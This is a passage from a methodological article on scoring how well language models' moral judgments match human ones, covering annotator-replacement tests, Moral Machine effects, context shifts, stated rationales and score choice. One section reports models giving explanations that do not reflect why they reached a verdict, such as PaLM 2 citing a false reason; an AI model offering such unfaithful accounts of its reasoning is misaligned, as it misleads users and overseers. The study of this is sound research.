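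Each participant saw only one version of a dilemma, either the original or one of up to three variations, so each version probably had about 33 answers. Two groups of 33 people would land in the same class only about 54% of the time if the population is evenly split on a dilemma, but almost always if four in five people choose the same action. With ten dilemmas of each kind, a second group of people would match the first on about 77%. GPT-4o-Mini, which is 35 points below a perfect score, would then be 12 points below a second group of people. With only 20 dilemmas, chance can also easily move a score by ten points, so we can't tell whether the best models in this study are clearly worse than people or nearly as good.

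### Leaving one person out

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare a model with individual human annotators to test formally whether it can replace them. The test needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator and checks, for each item, whether the model's label or that person's label matches more of the remaining annotators. The label that matches more gets credit, and both get credit if they tie. The researcher then compares the share of items on which the model got credit with the person's share.

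Calderon and colleagues allow the model's share to be lower than the person's by a margin, because the model's labels are cheaper. They set the margin at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model wins against a person if a statistical test shows that it falls short by less than the margin. The researcher repeats the test for every annotator, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

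In the invented data, four people accept the comforting lie and six condemn it, as Model A does. Each person who accepts the lie agrees with three of the other nine people, while Model A agrees with six of them, so Model A gets the credit. Model A ties with each person who condemns the lie, and it never loses on any item. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on every item, a model that always gives the majority label is at least as close to the other annotators as the annotator it is compared with. For numerical ratings, the same is true of a model that always gives the mean. Model B, which gives the minority label on the two contested items, gets credit in 68 of the 80 comparisons. The ideal replacement under this test is therefore a model that never gives a minority answer. This suits a researcher who wants one label per item, but it is a poor fit for studying moral disagreement.

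The margin can also allow a model to pass despite serious errors. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 items and the model contradicts all three on ten of them. Against each expert, the model gets credit on 90 items and the expert on 100. The difference of 0.1 is within the experts' margin of 0.2, so the model beats all three and passes, even if the ten items are acts like kicking a dog. A smaller margin would help, but requiring the model to beat more than half of the annotators would not.

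The test works less well where people disagree a lot, because the remaining annotators are then an inconsistent standard and the model rarely does clearly better than the person left out. Calderon and colleagues tried it on ten data sets, none of them about moral judgment, with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and other models from 2024. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed.

It also requires the same people to label every item, which rules out forum data where different commenters judge each dilemma. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement. Their version draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than 10% of the disagreement that already exists among people. It repeats this many times with resampled items. The three experts in the example never disagree, so no loss is permitted and the model that contradicts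 them on ten items fails. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets. With each model's best prompt, the models passed in 95 of 201 cases. The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on a chance-corrected scale, and warn that a model can pass without agreeing with a smaller group of annotators. To check for this, they suggest running the test within each group separately.

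### Asking the same person twice

These ceilings don't apply to a model that predicts one particular person, because its accuracy is limited by that person's own consistency, not by other people's answers. To measure this consistency, researchers ask the same people the same questions again some weeks later and record how often they repeat their answers. The normalized accuracy of a digital twin is its raw accuracy divided by this retest consistency. If a model correctly predicts 72% of a person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the normalized accuracy is 0.90.

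A normalized accuracy of 0.90 can overstate how much a model knows about an individual, because a baseline that gives everybody the majority verdict might score 0.85 on the same questions. If the person's own consistency is 80%, the model's accuracy is 72% and the baseline's is 68%, then the model has gained four of the 12 points between the baseline and the person's own consistency, or a third. Reporting that fraction, or the three raw figures, makes this clear.

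Dividing a model's accuracy by people's consistency also raises its score most where people are least consistent. If someone repeats only half of their yes/no answers on hard dilemmas, a coin flip gets a normalized accuracy of 1.0 for that person. Averaging that score with those of steadier people raises the result, although the model has predicted nothing about this person. The same can happen with contested items, on which people are more likely to change their answers than on easy ones.

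Retest consistency is not an upper limit on accuracy either. Suppose a woman accepts a certain kind of lie 80% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always predicts "acceptable" will be right 80% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 0.8 / 0.68 ≈ 1.18. The limit can also be too high, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. And some people change their minds between the two sessions for good reasons, perhaps after caring for a dying parent. Dividing by retest consistency counts their new answer as noise, although it may be the one researchers should want the model to predict.

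## Agreement on what changes a judgment and on the reasons for it

Two judges can agree that a son should not lie to his dying father and still react differently to new facts. If the father has asked for the truth, one judge may condemn the lie more firmly while the other's judgment stays the same. Scores on the original case don't show this difference, so some researchers alter the cases and compare how people's and models' answers change. Others compare the reasons people and models give.

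### The effect of one feature

The usual measure of how a feature changes a judgment is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance of choosing an option when the researcher changes one of its features. It comes from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between options whose features vary.

Suppose a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each group has either one or three people, crossing on either a green or a red light. This gives four kinds of group and six pairs of different kinds. Ten people choose which group to save in each pair.

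| Pairing | People who save the first group |
|---|---|
| Three on green, one on green | 9 |
| Three on red, one on red | 9 |
| Three on green, three on red | 8 |
| One on green, one on red | 8 |
| Three on green, one on red | 10 |
| Three on red, one on green | 7 |

Each kind of group appears in three pairings. People save the group of three crossing on green in 9, 8 and 10 of the ten choices in each pairing, a rate of 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.6 for three on red, 0.4 for one on green and 0.1 for one on red. Having three people instead of one raises the rate by 0.5 both on green (0.9 − 0.4) and on red (0.6 − 0.1), so the AMCE of number is 0.5. Crossing on green instead of red raises the rate by 0.3 for either group size, so the AMCE of the light is 0.3.

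The two number effects are equal here, but an average can hide a difference between them. If a model favoured the larger group on green and the smaller one on red by the same margin, its AMCE for number would be 0, even though number affected its choices. The AMCE also depends on which pairings the researcher includes. Without the two pairings in which both groups are the same size, the AMCE for number rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the answers are the same.

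### One distance from nine effects

To compare a model with people, a researcher can compute the same effects for both and combine the gaps into a Euclidean distance:

d = √Σ(model's effect − human effect)²

In the example, a model with a number effect of 0.5 and no light effect is 0.3 away from people. A model with the same light effect as people but a number effect of only 0.2 is also 0.3 away. The distance therefore doesn't distinguish a model that gives no weight to the law from one that gives too little weight to the number of lives.

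*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) applied this method to 52 models from 2023 and 2024. The original Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers gave each model between 5,000 and 50,000 such scenarios and estimated nine effects, such as the preference for sparing humans over pets, the young over the old, and pedestrians over passengers. The closest model, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, was 0.6 away from people.

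Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.2 1B were both 1.2 away from people's preferences, but for different reasons. Claude 3 Opus favoured humans over pets more strongly than people do (0.9 against 0.6). It also favoured passengers, less fit people and people of lower status, while people lean the other way. Llama 3.2 1B leaned towards saving the pets.

For a program that chose by coin flip, all nine effects would be 0. Its distance from people would be between 1.1 and 1.2, calculated from the rounded human effects that bin Ahmad and Takemoto quote. Neither model is closer to people than that program, and Gemma 2 2B is much further away, at 2.0.

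The distance can also change little when a model's preference reverses completely. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians (−0.7), and a later version favoured pedestrians (0.7). The human effect is 0.1, so the gap on this feature shrank only from 0.8 to 0.6. Anyone deciding whether to use such a model in a car would want to see the nine effects separately.

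### When added context moves a judgment

Sauter and Schirmer applied the same idea to ordinary dilemmas by adding context to 302 of them. In one, a gang holds hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family". The contextual preference shift is the marginal action likelihood of the rule-breaking action with the added context, minus the likelihood without it. The AMCE of each kind of context is the average shift over the scenarios.

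Two of the invented items show how a shift differs from a position. Suppose the father in item 4 has asked for the truth, and the brother in item 5 committed tax fraud to pay for their mother's operation. Suppose also that each addition lowers the share of people who accept the act by 0.2.

| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting lie, original | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
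| Comforting lie, father asked for the truth | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Shift | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| Report of tax fraud, original | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Report of tax fraud, money paid for an operation | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Shift | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.08 |

Model B disagrees with the majority on both original items, but its judgments shift exactly as much as people's do. Model A matches the majority verdict in all four rows, but its judgments either stay the same or shift completely. Some real models behave like Model A. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, added consequences moved people moderately but completely reversed some models' preferences.

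When Sauter and Schirmer added context to their scenarios, nearly all of the 22 models they tested moved towards breaking the rule, usually by 0.05 to 0.15. On average, added consequences moved the models most. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. These people moved most when the person in need was someone close to them (0.122), followed by when the text described suffering (0.105), and least when consequences were added (0.083). Sauter and Schirmer conclude that people and models respond most to different kinds of context.

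Consequences shifted the models' judgments more than relationships did under each of the four moral rules in the survey. The order is less certain for people, because the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.04 to 0.13 for consequences and 0.05 to 0.19 for relationships). Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have weakened the effect of consequences.

An average shift doesn't show whether a model's judgments shift on the same scenarios as people's. To measure that, Sauter and Schirmer computed Spearman's ρ between the human and model shifts across the 20 scenarios. The table gives results for five of the 22 models, with their agreement with people on the original scenarios in the second column.

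| Model | Agreement on originals | ρ, consequences | ρ, emotion | ρ, relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small model from 2023, agreed with people on only about a third of the original scenarios, but when consequences and emotion were added, its judgments shifted more like people's than those of any other model in the table. Sauter and Schirmer conclude from cases like this that agreement on the original scenarios and agreement on the shifts are "largely detached".

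That wording is too strong for their own results, and their appendix uses the milder "partially decoupled". Across all 22 models, the average of a model's three ρ values correlates at about 0.6 with its base agreement. Models that agree more with people on the original cases therefore tend to follow people's shifts better. There are exceptions, so a good base score doesn't guarantee human-like shifts in a particular model.

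With only 20 scenarios, ρ has to reach about 0.45 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only six of the 66 published values do. The human shifts are also noisy, because they are differences between two shares that are each based on about 33 answers. Sampling alone gives such a difference a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.12. The published effect sizes imply that people's shifts under added consequences varied across scenarios by only about 0.11. There may have been almost no stable differences between scenarios for a model to match, so a low ρ in that column is weak evidence against a model.

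How far a judgment shifts also depends on where it starts. Sauter and Schirmer found that people barely moved on scenarios where nearly everyone already chose the same action, while models that started out more cautious often moved a lot. Part of this difference comes from the starting points, so comparing only the shifts would overstate the difference in sensitivity.

A shift in a model's judgment is evidence of moral sensitivity only if morally irrelevant changes to the case don't produce similar shifts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Zhang, 2026) found that emotionally charged images and stories unrelated to the case moved models' judgments by over 30%, even in unambiguous scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not run this kind of control, so some of the effect of the hostages' screams could come from the emotional language and not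 from the suffering it describes. Schröder and colleagues' rewording test checks for the opposite problem, that models' judgments move too little when a small change in wording alters the act.

Other comparisons of how judgments shift also have small human samples. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that positive emotions made most models more accepting of an act and negative emotions made them less accepting, with weaker effects in Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.1. Its human ratings come from four annotators, who judged three versions of each of 100 situations.

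### Comparing the grounds that people and models cite

Two judges may also condemn the same act for different reasons. A rationale profile shows what share of all the reasons cited falls into each category, such as harm, honesty or fairness. Machidon and colleagues had their annotators and seven models pick reasons from fixed lists, then calculated the average absolute difference between the human and model shares.

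In the commonsense part of the test, prohibition of harm was the most common reason given by both people (41.3% of mentions) and the three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 (34.7%). The frontier models cited respectfulness more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%), while people more often cited honesty and keeping promises. In the justice part, people chose "deserved" more often than "not deserved" (52.0% against 37.3%), but the frontier models chose "not deserved" slightly more often (46.0% against 44.0%).

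The largest difference concerned excuses. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?", and the driver replies that he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across all such items, people's most common choice was "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. Machidon and colleagues interpret this as models responding to how bad the situation is instead of whether the excuse bears on the duty. That fits the toll booth item, but stealing a car is also morally wrong, so some of the gap may come from annotators and models understanding the labels differently. There were only five annotators in total, so a shared reading of one label could shift the overall human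 results.

Profiles, like shares of verdicts, can match even when individual answers differ, so Machidon and colleagues also compared grounds item by item. Where annotators could choose several grounds, they used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of grounds cited by both judges divided by the number cited by at least one. If one judge cites harm and respect and the other cites harm and justice, the overlap is 1/3. Where annotators could choose only one, they used the share of items on which the two choices matched.

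| Grounds compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Ground for a justice verdict | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

People share few principles with each other, so there is little reason to expect a person and a model to share many. On the two lists of principles, a model overlaps with a person nearly as much as two people overlap with each other. Models fall further short of that human overlap on the status of an excuse and on justice. The three frontier models resemble each other much more than people do, so someone who consulted all three would get a narrower range of reasons than someone who asked three people.

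Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's profile was considerably further from the human one. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found that the larger and more capable models differed more from people in how much weight they gave to different moral concerns. Its author calls the results preliminary because they depend on a single human sample.

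### How many values come up

Russo and colleagues measured how varied the reasons were. They used a language-model classifier to extract the values mentioned in Reddit comments and in the models' explanations, then grouped 3,783 expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten made up 35.2%. If all 60 values were equally common, any ten would make up 17%. Nine values are in both top tens, but they made up a far larger share of the models' mentions. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

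They also computed the normalised entropy of the values cited for each dilemma, which is 0 when every explanation cites the same value and 1 when all values are equally common. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. If the maximum is set by the 60 values, these averages are equivalent to about ten equally common values per dilemma for people and between six and seven for models. That gap is much smaller than the one between 35.2% and 81.6%, probably because models cite the same few values on every topic, while the values people cite change with the dilemma.

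Part of the difference arises because about 32 commenters judged each dilemma, each with their own vocabulary, while one model wrote the same number of explanations in one style. One person who explained 32 verdicts might also rely on a handful of values. The instructions probably mattered too, because each model, unlike the commenters, was told to act as an impartial moral evaluator and to give a concise explanation. When Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values drawn from human comments, the share of the top ten values fell to 51.3%, so the models can write about a wider range of values than they do by default.

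### Whether a stated reason explains the verdict

These scores compare the reasons people and models write down, which may not be the reasons they reached their verdicts. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked an older model, Google's PaLM 2, to explain choices that differed from people's. When it saved the smaller of two groups, it often explained that fewer people would die. It gave the same explanation when the groups were equal in size. The explanation was false in both situations, so it can't describe a fact about the case that led to the choice.

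Newer models write more convincing explanations, but these may be no better as evidence of why a model reached its judgment. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, on non-moral questions, frontier models often produce reasoning that supports an answer they were already biased towards. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that the principled language in models' moral explanations may be a surface effect of the training that makes them acceptable assistants. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. An incomplete explanation can still contain a real cause. Writing out reasons can also change the verdict, as it did when van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict.

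People's stated reasons are open to the same doubt. In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist account, which Sauter and Schirmer draw on, immediate emotional reactions drive moral approval more than deliberation does. If he is right, many of the reasons that annotators tick are justifications they found after reaching a judgment. Comparing rationale profiles would then show how similarly people and models defend their verdicts. That is still useful to know when a model gives advice, because users read its reasons and may repeat them. Machidon and colleagues don't claim that their comparison shows more than this, and they say that stated rationales are not evidence of what caused a model's output.

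Changing the case gives a better test of a stated reason. Suppose a model's stated reason for condemning the comforting lie is that the father would want to know the truth. The researcher can add that the father has asked his family not to tell him. If the model's probability of accepting the lie rises, the stated reason probably had some influence. If the probability stays the same, the stated reason may have had no influence, or a second reason, such as a general rule against lying, may have been enough on its own. To tell these apart, the researcher has to remove the second reason as well.

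## Why the same model gets different scores

The table below shows the three invented models scored in nine ways on the same eight items. The nine scores produce six different rankings, and every model comes first on at least one score and last on at least one other.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | C, B, A |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | C, B, A |
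| Lin's coefficient | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 | B, A, C |
| Majority accuracy | 100% | 75% | 100% | A and C tied, B |
| Three-class agreement (0.4 to 0.6 is ambiguous) | 75% | 100% | 100% | B and C tied, A |
| Mean distance between shares | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.225 | B, A, C |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.101 | B, A, C |
| Cross-entropy, no smoothing | infinite | 0.39 | 0.68 | B, C, A |
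| Accuracy on single answers, each prediction drawn from the model's probabilities | 87.5% | 82.5% | 63.4% | A, B, C |

A reader would pick Model C if a paper reported only r, but would rule it out if the paper reported only the distance between shares.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out why two scores differ, a researcher can change one feature of a model's answers and recompute both. In the next table, Model C's answers return to the full human scale, Model A gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, and Model B's answers to the two contested items change from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.49 and 0.51.

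| Change | Pearson's r | Majority accuracy | Mean distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, scale restored | 1.00 → 1.00 | 100% → 100% | 0.225 → 0 | 0.68 → 0.36 |
| Model A, less certain | 0.92 → 0.92 | 100% → 100% | 0.125 → 0.125 | infinite → 0.55 |
| Model B, nudged past 0.5 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 75% → 100% | 0.050 → 0.023 | 0.39 → 0.37 |

Model C's only fault is squeezing the human shares into the range from 0.30 to 0.70. Restoring the scale makes it a perfect model, but r and majority accuracy don't change because they were already perfect. Similar shifts and squeezes occur in real data. Hagihara and Miyazawa had four models rate 695 English words on 21 features, including how easily an adult's body can interact with the thing the word names. On that feature, GPT-4o-mini put the words in nearly the human order (ρ = 0.83), but the spread of its ratings was far from the human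 one (Jensen-Shannon divergence = 0.39). Across the 21 features, those with a higher ρ tended to have a lower divergence. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.44 for GPT-4o to −0.71 for Llama-3.1-70B, so one score accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in the other.

Model A's certainty mainly affects its cross-entropy. Making the model less certain doesn't change r or majority accuracy. The mean distance also stays the same, because the distance grows by 0.1 on each of the four unanimous items and shrinks by 0.1 on each of the other four. But the cross-entropy falls from infinity to 0.55, which is better than Model C's.

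Model B shows the effect of a threshold. Its majority accuracy rises by 25 points, entirely because its answers cross 0.5. If Model B gave 0.51 for the comforting lie and 0.49 for the tax report, it would still score 75%. If the two numbers were swapped, it would score 100%, although its mean distance from people would change by only 0.005.

Sauter and Schirmer faced the same problem when they counted how often added context reversed a model's verdict. A small shift can reverse a verdict when the model's original answer is close to 0.5, so they also report how many of each model's answers fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Models with more answers in that range usually had more reversals. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were exceptions, with few answers near 0.5 but many reversals, so thresholds alone can't explain their reversals.

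Scores also depend on the mix of items. On the six items where at least nine in ten people agree, the mean distance is 0 for Model B, 0.03 for Model A and 0.28 for Model C. On the two contested items, it is 0.20 for Model B, 0.40 for Model A and 0.06 for Model C. The overall ranking of B, A, C holds because only a quarter of the items are contested. Model C would overtake Model A if contested items made up more than 42% of the set, and would also overtake Model B if they made up more than two thirds.

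Majority accuracy also depends on the mix of items in the test. In the test by Machidon and colleagues, Gemma 12B came last and Gemma 27B came fourth, but the two would have tied without the utilitarian items.

### Twenty-two models on twenty dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer report several scores for each of their 22 models on the 20 dilemmas that 132 people also judged. The table shows eight of them, with each model's rank among the 22 in brackets. Lower values are better for the mean absolute error and the cross-entropy.

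| Model | Three-class agreement | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.65 (1st) | 0.273 (7th) | 2.801 (17th) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 (2nd) | 0.240 (1st) | 1.789 (13th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 (joint 3rd) | 0.313 (10th) | 1.664 (10th) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.50 (joint 3rd) | 0.367 (18th) | 2.881 (19th) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.45 (joint 6th) | 0.261 (5th) | 0.762 (2nd) |
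| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 (joint 6th) | 0.412 (21st) | 3.435 (21st) |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 0.35 (joint 16th) | 0.257 (4th) | 0.821 (3rd) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.30 (joint 21st) | 0.252 (2nd) | 0.743 (1st) |

Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, changes rank the most, from joint last on agreement to first on cross-entropy. GPT-4o-Mini drops from first to 17th. Across all 22 models, the rank correlation between agreement and mean absolute error is only about 0.1. Between agreement and cross-entropy it is about −0.3, so models that agreed more with people tended to have worse cross-entropy, though with so few models this could be chance. Mean absolute error and cross-entropy rank the models fairly similarly, with a correlation of about 0.76.

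The main cause is how often a model is undecided. The share of people choosing an action was between 0.3 and 0.7 on 60% of the dilemmas. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models gave answers in that range on at most 20% of them, Claude 3 Haiku on 50%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on between 50% and 65%. A decisive model can be in the same class as people on many dilemmas but still get a very high cross-entropy wherever it rules out an action that many people chose. Sauter and Schirmer describe this as overconfidence.

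A low cross-entropy on these dilemmas is weak evidence that a model understands people. A program that gave 0.5 for every dilemma would have a cross-entropy of 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base-2 logarithms. If the models' scores use base 2, 15 of the 22 models did worse than this program, and if they use natural logarithms, all of them did. Llama-2-7B-Chat may also rank first partly because it refused or gave an unusable answer far more often than the other models, and a question form without any valid answer counts as 0.5.

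The ranks of the decisive models partly depend on how the researchers treated zero probabilities. They estimated each probability from 60 replies, so the smallest nonzero estimate is 1/60. If GPT-4o-Mini's probabilities never fell below 1/60, its cross-entropy could not exceed about 1.8 with natural logarithms, or 2.6 with base 2, given its mean absolute error. Its score of 2.8 suggests that the researchers replaced zeros with a number much smaller than 1/60. A larger replacement would have lowered the score and might have raised the model's rank.

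Sauter and Schirmer say that Claude 3 Haiku mirrors human hesitation, while the indecision of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct comes from noise. Their evidence is that Claude 3 Haiku has higher agreement, at 0.45 against 0.30 and 0.35 for the other two. With 20 dilemmas, that is nine against six and seven, which is a small difference to base this distinction on.

A more direct test would check whether a model's answers are divided on the same dilemmas as people's. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), a study of how models label emotions in text, offers a way to do this. For each text, it computes the entropy (a measure of how evenly the answers spread) of the human answers and of the model's answers, then correlates the two across texts. On the invented data, this correlation is 1.00 for Models B and C. It is undefined for Model A, whose entropy is the same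 for every dilemma.

### One added sentence and one famous model

Nie and colleagues' older results on 62 moral stories show how much a single model's scores can differ. They report three-class agreement, the AUC (how well a model separates accepted from rejected stories) and two distance measures. Their table includes text-davinci-002 with and without an extra sentence in its prompt.

| Model | Three-class agreement | AUC | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
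|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.9% | 0.74 | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| text-davinci-002 | 32.3% | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| text-davinci-002 with "James is a consequentialist" | 40.4% | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| text-davinci-003 | 20.2% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 2.61 |

GPT-4 had the best agreement and AUC of all the models tested, but its cross-entropy was much worse than that of the older text-davinci-002. Nie and colleagues warn against comparing the two models, because GPT-4 had to choose a label while text-davinci-002 was scored on its answer probabilities. Choosing a label leaves less room to express doubt, so this method may explain some of GPT-4's apparent overconfidence.

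Comparing text-davinci-002 with itself under different prompts avoids that problem. Nie and colleagues used a program that writes and tests prompts, and the best one it found for the moral stories was "James is a consequentialist", meaning someone who judges acts by their outcomes. With this prompt, agreement rose by eight points and both distances improved, but the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

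The most likely explanation is that the sentence pulled the model's answers towards the middle. Nearly half of the stories divided people, so a model that kept its answers near 0.5 would score well on agreement without separating acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. The evidence is noisy, since the AUC uses only 33 stories and has a standard error of about 0.1, and the agreement scores have a margin of error of about nine points. Still, a researcher who saw only agreement and the distances would have concluded that the prompt helped.

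Personas had a similar effect on the same model. Agreement was 37.1% with the best persona and 18.5% with the worst, but the AUC was 0.58 with both. The model separated the stories equally well with either persona, so agreement probably differed because its answers shifted relative to the cut-offs at 0.4 and 0.6.

In the study by Dillion and colleagues, text-davinci-003's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human averages. On Nie and colleagues' stories, its mean absolute error was 0.51. A program that always answered 0.5 would have done better, since its error can't exceed 0.5. The two studies used different cases and measured agreement differently, and Nie and colleagues asked a yes/no question instead of asking for a rating. We can't tell how much each difference contributed, but the 0.95 clearly doesn't describe how well the model agrees with people in general.

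### Choosing a score for the purpose

A psychologist who is piloting vignettes mainly needs to know their order. Spearman's ρ is useful for this if she computes it on cases as similar to each other as the ones she will choose between. A correlation over a set that runs from atrocities to rescues would mislead her. On the 30 original scenarios of Schröder and colleagues, for example, a model can score 0.99 just by telling good from bad. If she is looking for contested cases instead, she needs to know whether the model is uncertain where people disagree, so the correlation between entropies is more useful. Majority accuracy would be the worst measure for her, since Model A has a perfect score on it but can't identify any contested cases.

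A researcher who wants a model to stand in for a sample of participants usually cares about the difference between two versions of a story. Correlation is misleading here because it ignores the size of effects. If an added detail lowers the share of people who accept an act by 0.30, a model that squeezes the scale as Model C does would show a drop of 0.12. The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so a researcher who used the model's answers to plan a study would recruit about six times as many people as needed. If the model stretched the scale instead, the study would be too small. The researcher should therefore compare the model's effects with those in people, along with the average ratings and their spread.

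*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) takes this approach. Participants judged a person who kept quiet about wrongdoing or reported it internally, externally or publicly. Each correlation between people and a model uses only four averages, one per version, so the study relies on the differences between versions and on the absolute ratings. The correlation for prosocial motives was especially uncertain because a narrow range of ratings makes a correlation harder to estimate, even if the model follows people closely. In one sample of 125 people, the average rating of these motives ranged only from 2.80 to 3.53 across the four versions, while the average rating of duty ranged from 2.37 to 5.62.

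Labelling text is a different task because the researcher wants one label per passage and is often looking for something rare. Overall agreement can be high despite errors on the rare label, so precision and recall for that label are better measures. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), models had to find passages in which the writer moralizes. Many flagged passages just because they contained words such as "duty" or "wrong", even in neutral descriptions or quotations. On one test set, five models in seven configurations produced 729 of these false positives.

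One of that study's agreement measures is PABAK, a version of kappa that ignores how common each label is. With two labels, it equals twice the share of matches minus 1. When one label is rare, a useless program can score higher than a useful model. On the set of 190 condemned and 10 accepted acts, the program that always prints "unacceptable" gets 0.90, and the model that judges 90% of each kind correctly gets 0.80.

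The baseline for labelling should be a cheaper tool that does the same job. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* had ChatGPT detect moral language in 2,983 social media posts and compared it with a small BERT model trained on other posts. According to the paper, earlier classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.50 or lower on individual moral values, and trained annotators also vary a lot on this task. An F1 of 0.60 might therefore be good here, although it would be poor on most easier tasks.

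Agreement scores don't measure whether a model gives users good advice. Machidon and colleagues treat their own majority labels as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". Majority accuracy is useful on easy items because it can identify a model that approves of kicking a dog. On contested items, it is better to check how accurately the model describes the range of human opinion and whether its verdict stays the same when the question is reworded. The distance between the model's and people's shares of each verdict is misleading for this purpose because a model can lower it by giving different users different answers to the same question.

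That distance is the right measure of how well a model represents a divided public, as long as the researcher reports it separately for contested items. An average over all items can look good because of the easy ones, and Russo and colleagues avoid this by using consensus bands. The researcher should also check whether the model ever gives the minority's answer. Majority accuracy is misleading here because Model A scores 100% without ever giving the answer of the four in ten people who accept the comforting lie.

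### What to report

A reader can judge an agreement score if the study reports the following:

1. The items, how the researchers chose them, and the consensus on each one. For rating scales, the standard deviation of the answers can replace the consensus.
2. A plot of the model's numbers against the human item means. For Model C it would show a line that is too flat, and for Model A two rows of points at 0 and 1.
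3. Two scores of different kinds, such as Spearman's ρ and the mean absolute error. Two distances between distributions add little to each other. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025), which compared models aligned with different communities, the Jensen-Shannon divergence correlated at 0.95 or higher with three other distances, including total variation.
4. A simple baseline on the same items. A program that always answers 0.5 is a natural choice for distances, and the most common verdict or a good/bad label for accuracy and correlation.
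5. A human ceiling for the same score, computed from the same number of raters.
6. The prompts, the order of the options, the temperature, the number of replies per item, and whatever the researchers entered for refusals and zeros. They should also say whether the model reasoned before answering. Sauter and Schirmer switched reasoning off, then tested GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B with it on. The average probability of breaking the rule in the original dilemmas changed by no more than 0.016.
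7. Intervals that treat the items as a sample. The researchers draw a new set of the same size from the items, with repeats allowed, recompute the score, and do this a few thousand times. On the invented data, about one draw in ten would contain neither contested item, and Model B would then have a perfect score. The whistleblowing study resampled people instead, which shows how noisy the ratings are but not how the correlation would change with other versions of the story. For GPT-4o-Mini's agreement of 0.65 on 20 dilemmas, a standard 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.82 and includes the scores of the next ten models.
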